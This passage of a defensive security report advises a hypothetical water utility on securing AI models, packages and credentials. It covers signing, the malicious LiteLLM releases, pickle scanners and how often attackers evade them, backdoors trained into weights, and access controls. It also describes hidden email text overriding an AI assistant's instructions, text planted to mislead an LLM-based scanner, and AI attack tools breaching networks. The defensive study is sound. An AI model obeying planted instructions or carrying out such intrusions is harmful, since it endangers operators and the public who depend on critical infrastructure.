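2. It lists the hashes in a manifest. Each entry gives a file's path and its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same entries always produce the same text, and signs it.
4. Ashmere checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from the publisher Ashmere expected.
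5. Ashmere calculates the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it rejects the model.
6. The inference server loads the model.

Ashmere also has to reject files that aren't in the manifest. An extra pickle file could run an attacker's code even if every listed file matches.

CoSAI wants publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It wants customers to check the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model. For Ashmere, that means a check at every restart. If the server's disk reads a gigabyte a second, hashing the 56 gigabytes of weights takes about a minute.

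These steps would expose the altered tokenizer that HiddenLayer demonstrated on Microsoft's Phi-4 if Microsoft had signed the original and the operator required Microsoft's signature. They would not have stopped the account that uploaded two GGUF models and switched their chat templates four days later, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed the new version too.

CoSAI says that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, but this is true only for customers who check the signature and get the publisher's identity from somewhere other than the hub. An intruder who can replace the model can probably also change the identity shown on its hub page.

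### Who signs models

The main standard for checking a model's origin is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, HiddenLayer and Nvidia presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. According to OpenSSF, publishers can use OMS with Sigstore, an ordinary key pair or a certificate they issue themselves. A key pair may suit a utility whose servers have no internet access.

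Nvidia has used OMS to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF names Google's Kaggle as the other major hub with signing built in, but doesn't include Hugging Face, which is far larger than either, among its examples. Publishers on Hugging Face can upload a signature alongside a model, but users have to notice it and run the checking tool themselves. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could change that.

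Ashmere's pump model comes from a small publisher that may never sign anything. The engineer can still record the hashes of the version Ashmere tested. The hashes would reveal any later change to the model, but not who made it.

### Would these checks have caught the malicious LiteLLM releases?

In March attackers used stolen credentials to upload malicious LiteLLM packages directly to PyPI. In October an attacker took over LiteLLM's release pipeline and made it build from a malicious repository.

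| Customer's check | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on an older version with a recorded hash | Keeps the malicious release out | Keeps the malicious release out |
| Compare the new file with the hash shown on PyPI | Passes the bad file | Passes the bad file |
| Look for LiteLLM's signature | Catches it, if LiteLLM already signs its packages | Passes the bad file |
| Look for an attestation that names the release pipeline | Catches it, if LiteLLM already publishes attestations | Passes the bad file |
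| Require an attestation that names LiteLLM's public source code | Catches it, if LiteLLM already publishes attestations | Catches it, if the attestation records where the code really came from |
| Compare the package with the public source code | Catches it | Catches it, among some harmless differences |

The simplest precaution would have worked against both attacks, but checking signatures would have failed in October. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned signatures that would protect customers even if someone published a malicious release with stolen credentials, which was a good response to that attack. By October, LiteLLM was using Trusted Publishers and signing its container images, as Park (2026) recounts in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, but the pipeline signed the attacker's version too.

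The October attacker used LiteLLM staff's tokens to publish a malicious package through Trusted Publishers. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, had written after March that Trusted Publishers "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package this way.

LiteLLM's newer signatures have the same limit. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions from early December, under which customers check that the signature on a container image came from the release workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. The October attacker changed that repository, so an image from a similar attack would probably pass the check. The newer signatures do protect customers against theft of a signing key, because LiteLLM no longer stores one.

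An attestation would have exposed the October release only if it recorded where the pipeline fetched the package's code. Many attestations record only the repository in which the pipeline ran, which in this case was genuine. The build system would also have to write the record itself, because an attacker who controls the build instructions could otherwise enter the expected repository name.

Comparing the package with the public source code works in both cases, but it takes skill. Singh found three files in the October package that appeared nowhere in LiteLLM's public code. The source code archive on PyPI left those files out, so the only suspicious change visible there was one added line in a settings file. Other differences were harmless. LiteLLM's public label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked 1.108.0, and the package matched code from almost two hours later. Four other files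 had small edits that also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so an operator who rejected every package with a mismatch would have rejected legitimate releases too.

More customers may have started pinning by October, since downloads per minute were lower than in March. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package. That is about 480 a minute over an hour and 43 minutes, compared with about 780 in March. But the two attacks happened at different times of day, and Wiz and PyPI may have counted downloads differently.

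### Bills of materials

When an operator learns of a malicious release, it first needs to know whether it has the package. It can check a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components and their versions. An AI bill of materials also lists the models, the models they derive from, and the datasets used to build them.

Such a list is most useful for components that nobody at the operator chose. More than 2,300 packages depended on LiteLLM in March, so a utility could have had it without having heard of it. A vendor's product may also contain a model with an unsafe pickle file. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that CISA and its partners tell operators to demand software bills of materials from AI vendors. Operators should also ask for notices about vulnerabilities and find out whether they can switch the AI features off.

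A bill of materials goes out of date with the next update, so someone has to regenerate it, and someone at the operator has to be able to search it. For models, the training data entry will often be blank or vague because many developers don't publish what data they used. The list also doesn't show whether a component has been tampered with. An accurate list from 21 October would have included "LiteLLM 1.107.0", but nobody would have known there was a problem until the warnings came out.

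### Private mirrors

A private mirror is an operator's own store of approved models and packages. The operator's servers download from the mirror and can't reach the public sites. If a publisher deletes its account on a public site and a stranger takes over the name, the servers still get the approved copy. The operator can also restart its servers while a public site is offline or has been breached.

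The mirror must hold only approved files. Some mirrors automatically copy any package a server requests. Such a mirror could have fetched a malicious LiteLLM package at noon on 24 March and might have kept serving it after PyPI removed the original. An operator therefore needs a way to delete a bad file from the mirror and find every machine that installed it.

Running a mirror takes disk space and, more importantly, staff time. Someone must approve each new version, and if that person is busy, the servers fall behind on security fixes. The mirror is also a good target, because an intruder who can change its files can reach every server that uses it. A large power company probably needs a proper mirror with its own access controls. Ashmere has one gateway and one or two models, so it could manage with a protected folder, a lock file and a record of who approved what.

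### Waiting before an update

PyPI recommends a cooldown, which gives other people time to find malware in a new release before an operator installs it. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid each of the malicious LiteLLM releases. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to report malware.

If everyone waited to install new versions, some attacks might take longer to notice. FutureSearch discovered the March attack because one of its machines installed the new version and crashed. But detection doesn't always depend on a customer installing the compromised version. According to Park, a research team at the security company Upwind was the first to report the October release.

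Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This works only if an update is identified as a security fix, and developers sometimes don't disclose that. Hugging Face fixed the Transformers flaw on 4 March, but the public catalogue entry didn't appear until 24 May, 81 days later. An operator with a three-day wait could have installed the fix on 7 March, while one with a ninety-day wait would probably have gone without it until the entry appeared.

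Waiting a long time to install updates is becoming more dangerous because AI agents can study a published fix and work out how to attack machines that don't have it yet. LiteLLM says this is why it sends the most severe fixes to a private registry before releasing them publicly. In October, it had sent private customers fixes for flaws it planned to disclose on the 27th, six days after the malicious release. A customer that held back every public release for two weeks would have avoided the malicious one, but could have spent days running a gateway with publicly known flaws.

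Three days seems a reasonable default for an office system such as Ashmere's gateway, with an exception for urgent fixes. A person needs to confirm through a second source that a fix is urgent, because an attacker who controls a project can call a malicious release an urgent fix.

### What the law requires

EU law imposes duties on suppliers and operators but doesn't prescribe any one of these checks. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties are scheduled to start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to choose third-party components carefully and draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the direct components. A gateway included as a component of another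 component could therefore be missing from a bill that meets the legal minimum. The NIS2 directive covers operators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health. It requires them to manage supply-chain security, including the weaknesses of each direct supplier, under national laws that were due by October 2024.

US rules are more scattered. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. Each federal agency now decides what to ask for, which may include a bill of materials. CISA's advice on AI in OT is voluntary. The electricity sector has a mandatory reliability standard, CIP-010, which requires grid operators to verify the source and integrity of new software before installing it on their more important control systems, if the supplier provides a way to do so. The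 standard would not normally cover an AI gateway in a power company's office network.

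## How well do scanners and isolated loading catch malicious models?

Hashes and signatures don't show that a model is safe, so Ashmere Water's engineer also needs to find out what the file does. The engineer can scan the file before anyone uses it, or load it on a machine where it can do little harm.

Scanners catch most known malicious files but do much worse on files designed to evade them. Isolated loading gives better protection against hidden code. Neither method detects misbehaviour trained into the weights.

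### Lists of forbidden functions

A pickle file contains the names of the functions Python calls when it loads the file, so a scanner can read those names without running anything. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on uploads, and Protect AI's ModelScan check the names against a list of dangerous functions. ModelScan also checks some other formats.

The same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, Python's getattr fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, while YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it to rebuild part of its network. Qin and colleagues examined 21 popular model files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO variants, and found nothing malicious. PickleScan, ModelScan and another scanner, Fickling, flagged all 21.

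Fickling instead has a short list of approved functions and flags everything else. In Qin and colleagues' main test, it flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could read, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

Hugging Face's version of PickleScan uses both an allowlist and a denylist, and leaves the user to judge any function on neither. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that people who see many false alarms eventually stop reading the warnings. Those who do read them may still miss a harmful function with an innocent-sounding name.

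### Allowing only what a library needs

An approved list works better if it fits the model. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe a tool that builds one from the source code of the library that made the model:

1. The user chooses the library and the type of model that the file should contain.
2. PickleBall reads the library's code for that type and works out what Python needs in order to rebuild the model.
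3. It writes down which names the file may mention, and which of those Python may call as functions.
4. A modified pickle loader enforces these rules. It replaces anything else with a dummy object, which stops the program if something tries to use it.

The dummy objects let a harmless model load even if its file refers to something unexpected, such as leftover training settings, as long as the model never uses it.

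PickleBall still refused about a fifth of the harmless models in its test. Of the 51 it refused, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, mostly because their files use inconsistent names for the same code. It loaded 182 of the 189 models outside those two versions (96%). An operator's results therefore depend heavily on which library it uses. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it properly, which few utilities would be able to do.

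### Judging how a function is used

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner meant to determine what a suspicious function is for. The normal machine-learning library finds the pickle data, then DITTO simulates the instructions in it. It records calls that could be dangerous without running them.

A full record of the steps in loading a model file averages about 255,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. DITTO cuts the average to about 28,000 by removing routine steps, then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like normal loading. In a YOLO file, the language model can determine that getattr only fetches part of the network. In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that showed Python running the attacker's text as code.

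DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With the default, a DeepSeek model, it caught all 92 malicious files in the test. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, mostly demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The default model sometimes produced a correct explanation of why a file was harmless but still labeled it malicious.

An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers hid an attack behind a note saying that the operations were a standard part of loading, and DITTO still caught it. That is encouraging, but one attempt is weak evidence that DITTO would catch a determined attacker.

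### Watching a model load

Other tools run the model in an isolated environment and record its requests to the operating system. Digregorio and colleagues argue that this suits models better than ordinary software because loading a model is predictable. The program reads the model's file and reserves memory, and it has no obvious reason to open a password file or contact a server.

Their tool, RE-MOAT, has a list of expected actions for each library and stage of use, and reports any other action. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Because RE-MOAT checks effects, it doesn't need a description of how an attack works. It caught all 31 of the researchers' test attacks, including four that used a flaw nobody had yet made public.

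RE-MOAT also checked 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that it raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, since nobody manually inspected the other 77,951. The researchers had left out 12% of the files they collected because the test machine lacked the software those files needed.

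*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a similar tool called ModelShield. It traces each operating system request to the loading or running step that caused it, then looks for 195 harmful patterns. One pattern is reading a file of remote-access keys and then sending out a similar amount of data. Reading the file alone doesn't raise an alarm, which keeps false alarms down but lets some suspicious behaviour through.

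### How the tools compare

Kellas and colleagues published their test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, and the later studies reused it. Ali and Case ran PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelShield on it. Digregorio and colleagues used a slightly corrected version, and Qin and colleagues included it in their own larger set.

| Tool | Test set | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged or refused | Typical time |
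|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 malicious, 252 harmless | 94% | 6.3% | 0.07 seconds |
| ModelScan | 84 malicious, 252 harmless | 89% | 6.3% | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleBall | 84 malicious, 252 harmless | 100% | 20.2% | 14 seconds once per library, then 1.75% longer loading |
| ModelShield | 84 malicious, 252 harmless | 56% | 0% | 12.3 seconds |
| RE-MOAT | 80 malicious, 254 harmless | 74% | 0% | Up to about 5.5 seconds of extra time |
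| PickleScan | 92 malicious, 959 harmless | 100% of those it could read | 28.7% of those it could read | 0.2 seconds |
| ModelScan | 92 malicious, 959 harmless | 92% of those it could read | 4.9% of those it could read | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 92 malicious, 959 harmless | 100% | 0.7% | 4.2 seconds |

These measurements use much the same malicious files, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would. The files are also well known, which helps scanners whose developers have had time to update their lists. PickleScan's false alarm rate rose from 6.3% to 28.7% on the larger set, so an operator may see a different rate from the published one on its own models. ModelScan could read only 79% of that set.

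The low scores for ModelShield and RE-MOAT depend largely on what counts as malicious. RE-MOAT missed 21 files, of which 18 did little more than print a message and the other three didn't work or never ran their hidden code. Digregorio and colleagues consider all 21 harmless, and by that standard RE-MOAT made no mistakes. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful. It is reasonable not to call such files attacks, but Ashmere would probably want to refuse a pump model built to run hidden code, even if the code only printed a message.

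### How often attackers can get past

Liu and colleagues looked for gaps in four scanners, including two that Hugging Face ran. They found 22 ways that common libraries load pickle data, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Nearly all got past three of the scanners, and 89% got past the best one. A scanner that relies on lists can detect only the functions and file structures its developers have thought of, and Python's libraries contain a great many of both.

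Some developers have since closed gaps. Protect AI updated its online scanner. When Ali and Case tested a newer version of PickleScan in 2026, it caught 11 of 15 risky functions but only 3 of 10 ways of packaging the file. The 15 included some well-known dangerous functions, so the result doesn't directly measure progress.

At least one attacker has used a kind of packaging that Liu and colleagues had shown scanners to miss. In March 2026, Ali and Case found a supposed Qwen2 model on Hugging Face that gave its maker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

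In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 malicious models of three new types and tested five tools on each. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, and in 63% of those using the hardest type. Results varied widely by tool. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the malicious models. Fickling caught them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer, which monitors models as they load, caught 89% with no false alarms.

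The researchers blame incomplete lists, and tools that approve a function by its name without checking the code behind it. The attacks also required the victim to install or download extra code along with the model, so an operator that refuses such extras is harder to attack than the percentages suggest.

Many attacks don't use pickle files. Even a perfect pickle scanner would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, the fake Qwen2 models and November's uncensored models.

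### Why most alarms on a large hub are false

Düzgün's November scan found five malicious models among Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public repositories. Suppose that a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, a much lower rate than DITTO's:

- Real alarms: 5
- False alarms: 0.1% of 3,273,384, or about 3,273
- Share of alarms that are real: 5 out of 3,278, or about 0.15%

About 655 of every 656 alarms would be false, even though the scanner missed no malicious models. DITTO's rate of 0.7% would produce nearly 23,000 false alarms.

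Five is a lower bound, because Düzgün looked for only two kinds of tampering. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, about 250 times the rate in Düzgün's scan. They found 105 more by 19 August. They single out only two models in each group as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. If the rate among the 105,000 applied to the whole site, the imaginary scanner would raise about 1,280 real alarms, 28% of its total.

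Ali and Case checked 10,000 models with four scanners that read files without loading them. The scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

A large hub can supply enough computing power to check all its models. One copy of ModelShield checks about 4,856 models a day, so 100 copies could cover all of Hugging Face in a week. Reviewing thousands of alarms by hand is much harder, and a hub that removed every flagged model would delete many legitimate ones.

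### Scanning only 20 models

An operator that scans only the 20 models it intends to use has a much easier job. If the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless models, there is a 98% chance that it raises no false alarms. At PickleScan's rate of 28.7%, the operator could expect about six false alarms if all 20 models used pickle, and an engineer could investigate those files or choose other models.

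Scanning fewer models doesn't make each alarm more reliable. If the operator picked its 20 models at random from Hugging Face, and only five on the whole site were malicious, an alarm would still have a 0.15% chance of being real. But operators don't choose at random, and the engineer usually knows something about where a model came from. If one in 100 new uploads from unknown accounts offering pump models were malicious, an alarm from the same scanner about such an upload would have a 91% chance of being real. An alarm about a well-known model from its original developer would be much more likely to be false.

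It makes sense for Ashmere to treat any alarm as real until someone has explained it. At worst, a false alarm means the engineer spends a day or two finding another model.

### Converting a model in isolation

The engineer can also avoid ever loading the original file on a machine that matters, by converting the model to safetensors first:

1. Set up a temporary virtual machine and install the necessary software. Make sure that it holds no passwords, keys or company data, and then disconnect it from every network.
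2. Copy the model in, load it, and save the weights as a safetensors file.
3. Copy out only the new file and delete the virtual machine.
4. On a clean machine, open the new file with a safetensors loader and use it with model code from a trusted library.

Any code in the original file may run in step 2, but it has nothing to steal and no way to send anything out. The safetensors file can't contain that code, so this works even against code set to wait a month before acting.

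The malicious code could still interfere with the conversion, because it runs on the same machine. It might change the weights, or save a pickle file under a name ending in ".safetensors". The clean machine in step 4 must therefore accept only safetensors and never fall back to another format.

Ashmere's pump model also comes with a pickle file for rescaling the sensor readings. The engineer can open that file in the same virtual machine and copy out its few numbers as plain text.

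The old pickle file has to be deleted after conversion, or a program may load it by mistake. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often keep the old version alongside the new one. In March 2025, popular Hugging Face repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads.

If a model needs its publisher's own Python code, the converted file will contain the weights but not that code. Someone then has to review the code, or the operator has to keep running the model in isolation.

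### What isolated loading can't reveal

Isolation is less reliable as a test. A file that does nothing unusual when an engineer loads it in a virtual machine may still be harmful on the inference server. Ali and Case point out that hidden code may run only at a certain time or on a certain input, or may need a package that the test machine lacks. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it missed four files with code written for Windows. Malicious code might also detect monitoring and do nothing. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no models that did this, but RE-MOAT has no defence against it.

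A more basic limit is that conversion is meant to preserve the weights, so it also preserves any backdoor trained into them. The engineer can check the conversion by running the same sensor readings through the old and new versions, but matching answers would not reveal a backdoor that both versions contain. A doctored chat template or tokenizer would also survive if the engineer copied it across with the weights.

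Watching the model run doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights either, because the backdoor runs no code of its own. Kellas et al. and Digregorio et al. both exclude tampered weights from the attacks their tools are meant to stop, so a score of 100% in their tests isn't evidence that a model's forecasts can be trusted. The hypothetical pump model that underestimates wear in hot weather could pass every scanner in the table.

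## Which access controls stop an intruder before the control systems?

If every check fails and a malicious model or package is running at Ashmere Water, or a thief has one of its keys, the intruder still has to take several more steps to reach the pumps. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), co-written with four other US departments and agencies, also assumes that somebody is already inside. Under "zero trust", a system checks who is asking for access and whether they need it, even when the request comes from its own network.

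Most of the controls are ordinary ones.

| Route into Ashmere | What the intruder has | What blocks the next step | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Code running on the inference server | The server holds no passwords and can't open connections | The intruder explores the office network |
| Package | Code running on the AI gateway | The gateway can connect only to the AI provider | The gateway's keys and passwords go to the attacker |
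| Server | The address of an inference server | A firewall and a login | A stranger uses the model or attacks flaws in the server |
| Key | Access to one of Ashmere's accounts | The key works only for the language model | The thief reads the historian backup or creates more keys |

### Servers that can't call out

The pump-failure model only has to read the night's sensor data and write a list. Ashmere's engineer can run the model's inference server under an account that can only read one folder and write to another, and have a firewall block every connection the server tries to open. Malicious code in the model would still run and could falsify the list, but it would find little worth stealing and couldn't send anything out or receive instructions.

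Without the firewall rule, the same code could download more tools and search the office network for a way to reach the pumps. The AI agent in the Monterrey attack found the utility's industrial gateway within hours.

The AI gateway is harder to contain because it has to use the internet. The engineer can limit it to the AI provider's address, which would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages of March from sending out what they stole. This works less well when the permitted address belongs to a service that anyone can join, since the attacker may have an account there too. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore also advise operators to log connections to AI services and track how much data leaves each machine and account. Operators should investigate if, for example, a gateway that normally sends a few pages of text a night suddenly uploads a gigabyte.

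Ashmere may also have a small build pipeline that tests the gateway's settings and installs them. To avoid the weaknesses that exposed LiteLLM in March, the engineer can run any security scanner in a separate step and then have the pipeline request a short-lived token that can only install software on that server.

CERT-EU recommends checking which pipelines can read cloud credentials and limiting sensitive actions across the organisation. One action worth limiting is creating new access keys, which the intruder at the European Commission did on the first day.

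### Logins and firewalls

An inference server should accept requests only from the machines that need it. At Ashmere that may be a single computer in the planning office. If the server has no login of its own, as with Ollama, the engineer has to put a proxy with a login in front of it.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists web APIs without logins and weak administrator passwords among the ways in for the AI attack tool ARTEX. A login also needs a limit on failed attempts. *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours that take humans* (Okeke, 2026) reports that ARTEX made more than 151,000 failed logins in one campaign, at times 2,900 a minute.

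The firewall is still necessary because a software flaw can let an attacker bypass the login. That probably happened to the LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated.

### Keys that do only one job

The key in Ashmere's gateway should only be able to send questions to one language model, up to a spending limit. It shouldn't be able to open stored files or create other keys. The engineer should also give each program its own key, so that cancelling one key doesn't stop the other programs.

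An owner can't rely on a thief overlooking an unnecessary permission. The FBI found that ARTEX can check in less than a second what a stolen credential for Microsoft's cloud allows.

Workload identity removes the need to store a key. The system that runs a program confirms the program's identity to the cloud provider, which issues a token that expires after perhaps an hour. This leaves no permanent key for anyone to publish by mistake, as LiteLLM's staff did in a configuration file. But malicious code inside the program can usually request tokens just as the program does. Workload identity therefore protects better against a copied key than against an intruder who is still on the machine.

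It is also easier to set up for programs that already run in the cloud. Ashmere's gateway runs in the office, so the utility would first need a certificate or an identity service to prove which machine is making the request, and would have to protect that too. If the AI provider accepts only stored keys, the engineer can keep the key in a password vault and replace it regularly.

### How long does a stolen key work?

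Suppose that Ashmere replaces a key at fixed intervals and cancels the old one each time. If a thief steals the key at a random moment, it is equally likely to be at any point in its life. On average it is halfway through, so the thief can use it for half its full lifetime:

- A 90-day key works for another 45 days on average.
- A one-hour token works for another 30 minutes on average.

The thief has 1/2,160 as much time with the token, which may still be enough, depending on how long the thief needs. If a key lasts for time L and the thief needs time T, the chance that the key stays valid long enough is (L − T) / L, or zero if T is longer than L.

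T. Okeke describes an AI agent that went from searching GitHub for exposed keys to taking data from a company's Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets, within five minutes. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites a security company's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they entered.

| Time the thief needs | Example | Chance that a 90-day key lasts long enough | Chance that a one-hour token lasts long enough |
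|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The AI agent that took data from the key vault (Okeke) | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 29 minutes | Average time to get past the first system in 2025 (FBI) | Over 99.9% | 52% |
| 3 hours | Upper limit for gaining privileged access in some ARTEX attacks (FBI) | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 days | From the theft of the European Commission's key to the first alerts (CERT-EU) | 94% | 0% |

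The percentages are only a rough guide, because the examples don't all measure the time from stealing a key to using it. They do show that a one-hour token works very well against a slow thief and hardly at all against a fast one. Ashmere would need ten-minute tokens to cut the five-minute thief's chances to 50%.

Even very short-lived tokens can fail to stop an intruder. An intruder who stays on the machine can steal each new token as it arrives, and the malicious LiteLLM release of October repeated its theft every hour. An intruder can also use a short-lived token to create a permanent key, if the token's permissions allow it.

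Narrow permissions and limits on outgoing traffic therefore matter as much as a token's lifetime. If a token only permits queries to a language model, a thief can't use it to open a key vault, however fast the attack. If malicious code on the gateway can't send the token out, the thief never gets it. Some services can also refuse a token used from an unfamiliar address, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

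### The link to the pumps

Ashmere's historian is on the control side of the network, and the safety of its nightly link to the office depends partly on which side starts the transfer. If an office server logs in to the historian to fetch the readings, the firewall must let connections in, and the server must store a password that works on the control side. An intruder on the office network could then use that route and password to log in to the historian.

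CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the control network push data out, without giving the AI system permanent inbound access. The readings can go to a staging server between the control and office networks, where the office collects them and the operator logs every transfer.

A firewall between the office and control networks can allow only connections that begin on the control side. But replies still come back through those connections, so a flaw in the transfer software could let an attacker in. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, for example with a light transmitter on the control side and only a receiver on the office side. An intruder in the office network can't send anything back through it, even with valid passwords.

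With the diode, the historian gets no confirmation that the readings arrived, so the system may have to send them more than once. This is a minor drawback for Ashmere because the pump model needs only readings. If the utility later wanted the model to adjust pump speeds, it would need a connection into the control network and would lose much of the diode's protection.

A diode doesn't protect the other ways into a network. CISA warns that people can bridge an isolated network, for instance with a USB stick, and that badly written firewall rules can undo segmentation. Forgotten remote-access links are also a proven danger. Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) relays a warning from US agencies that hackers are reaching control devices through poorly secured remote-screen connections on the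 internet.

Engineers and equipment suppliers may still need remote access. CISA and its partners strongly recommend a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only remote entrance to the control network. It should require a second login step and ideally record each session. Limiting a supplier's access to an agreed maintenance period also protects Ashmere if the supplier is breached. In one attack the FBI describes, intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments through a single provider.

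The control network also needs its own user accounts. CISA advises against connecting the office and OT login systems. The FBI has seen ARTEX steal the master key of a Windows login system, which lets an intruder forge staff logins. If Ashmere used one login system for both networks, a theft like that in the office could also give the intruder the pump operators' accounts.

Security software on individual machines can also stop lateral movement. According to the FBI, it blocked several of ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that manage Windows logins. But ARTEX listed the machines that lacked it, so a few unprotected computers could undermine an otherwise good defence.

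### Human approval of the model's advice

Network controls don't stop a tampered model from giving bad advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to pass an AI system's recommendations through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. They urge more caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. For such AI, they recommend safety limits and readings from other sensors that trigger a human check.

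At Ashmere, the planner could require a mechanic's inspection before removing any pump from the maintenance schedule, whatever the model predicts. The agencies also suggest checking a model's forecasts for statistical outliers. That would catch a model that suddenly rated every pump as healthy, but perhaps not one that was wrong only in hot weather.

AI tools that read text from outside need a stricter rule. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls for systems built so that such a tool can't make payments, change records or alter settings without human approval. Telling the model to ask first isn't enough, because hidden text in an email might override that instruction. Ashmere's assistant should have an account that can save a draft work order but can't file one.

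Approval works only if the approver has time to think and another source of information. A planner who approves 200 drafts in a morning isn't really checking them. Ashmere would do better to let routine orders through with spot checks and have the planner look carefully at the few that cancel an inspection or take a pump out of service.

### Where old equipment gets in the way

CISA and its partners say that applying office-style zero trust everywhere in operational technology is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Older controllers were never designed for zero-trust controls. The agencies suggest substitutes for several of these controls.

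| Office control | Problem in OT | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each person | Old devices may lack modern login controls, so operators share accounts | Individual logins on the jump host, a vault for shared passwords, and locked rooms |
| Quick security updates | An update may mean stopping the process | Restrict the device's connections until the next maintenance period |
| Scanning the network to list every device | A scan can knock an old device offline | Listen to normal traffic |
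| Encrypting all messages | Encryption can delay messages, and an expired certificate could stop them | Sign messages so that devices can detect changes; encrypt links that leave the site |
| Security software on every machine | Old devices may be too weak to run it, and many products need a connection to their maker | Watch network traffic; deliver updates through a staging server |

These substitutes leave the weak device unchanged and restrict who can reach it. They depend heavily on good network segmentation and on someone checking that the segmentation still works.

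Operators also need a way around the access controls in an emergency. If the login system fails while a tank is overflowing, someone must still be able to stop the pump. CISA calls for emergency accounts with limited lifespans and strict auditing. Attackers would value these accounts too, so any use of one should alert a supervisor immediately.

The December 2025 principles have a similar difficulty. Some new OT devices have built-in AI and may need the internet to work, which conflicts with a control network that only sends data out. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection. The question is most useful before the purchase, because a utility that already owns the device may have to choose between its AI features and an isolated control network.

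CISA acknowledges that putting specialised device-tracking tools in every part of an OT network may be too expensive. A small utility could start with the boundary between its office network and the network that controls its pumps, where it has few connections to watch.

### Should the defences act automatically?

On 5 December the FBI said that organisations should automate their main containment measures, such as cancelling compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, and have staff review them afterwards. An alert that waits half an hour for a manager is of little use if an intruder needs only five minutes. Okeke quotes an FBI official, Jason Bilnoski, who believes that people can no longer defend against automated attacks of this kind.

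But a sudden disconnection in OT can be dangerous. CISA and partners including the FBI warn that isolating control systems can disrupt critical processes and may cause accidents. Operators who lose their screens might not see that a tank is about to overflow. Automatic shutdown also lets an attacker who can set off the alarm stop the plant without reaching a controller.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence switches off. If it blocks the gateway at three in the morning, Ashmere loses one day's maintenance list, whereas stopping the pumps could leave a hospital without water. The FBI's guide allows for this difference by telling organisations to decide in advance which protections run automatically and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service.

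For Ashmere, a sensible division might look like this:

| Warning | Automatic response | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the gateway's key from an unknown address | Cancel the key | When to issue a new one |
| The inference server tries to contact another machine | Disconnect the server | Whether to rebuild it |
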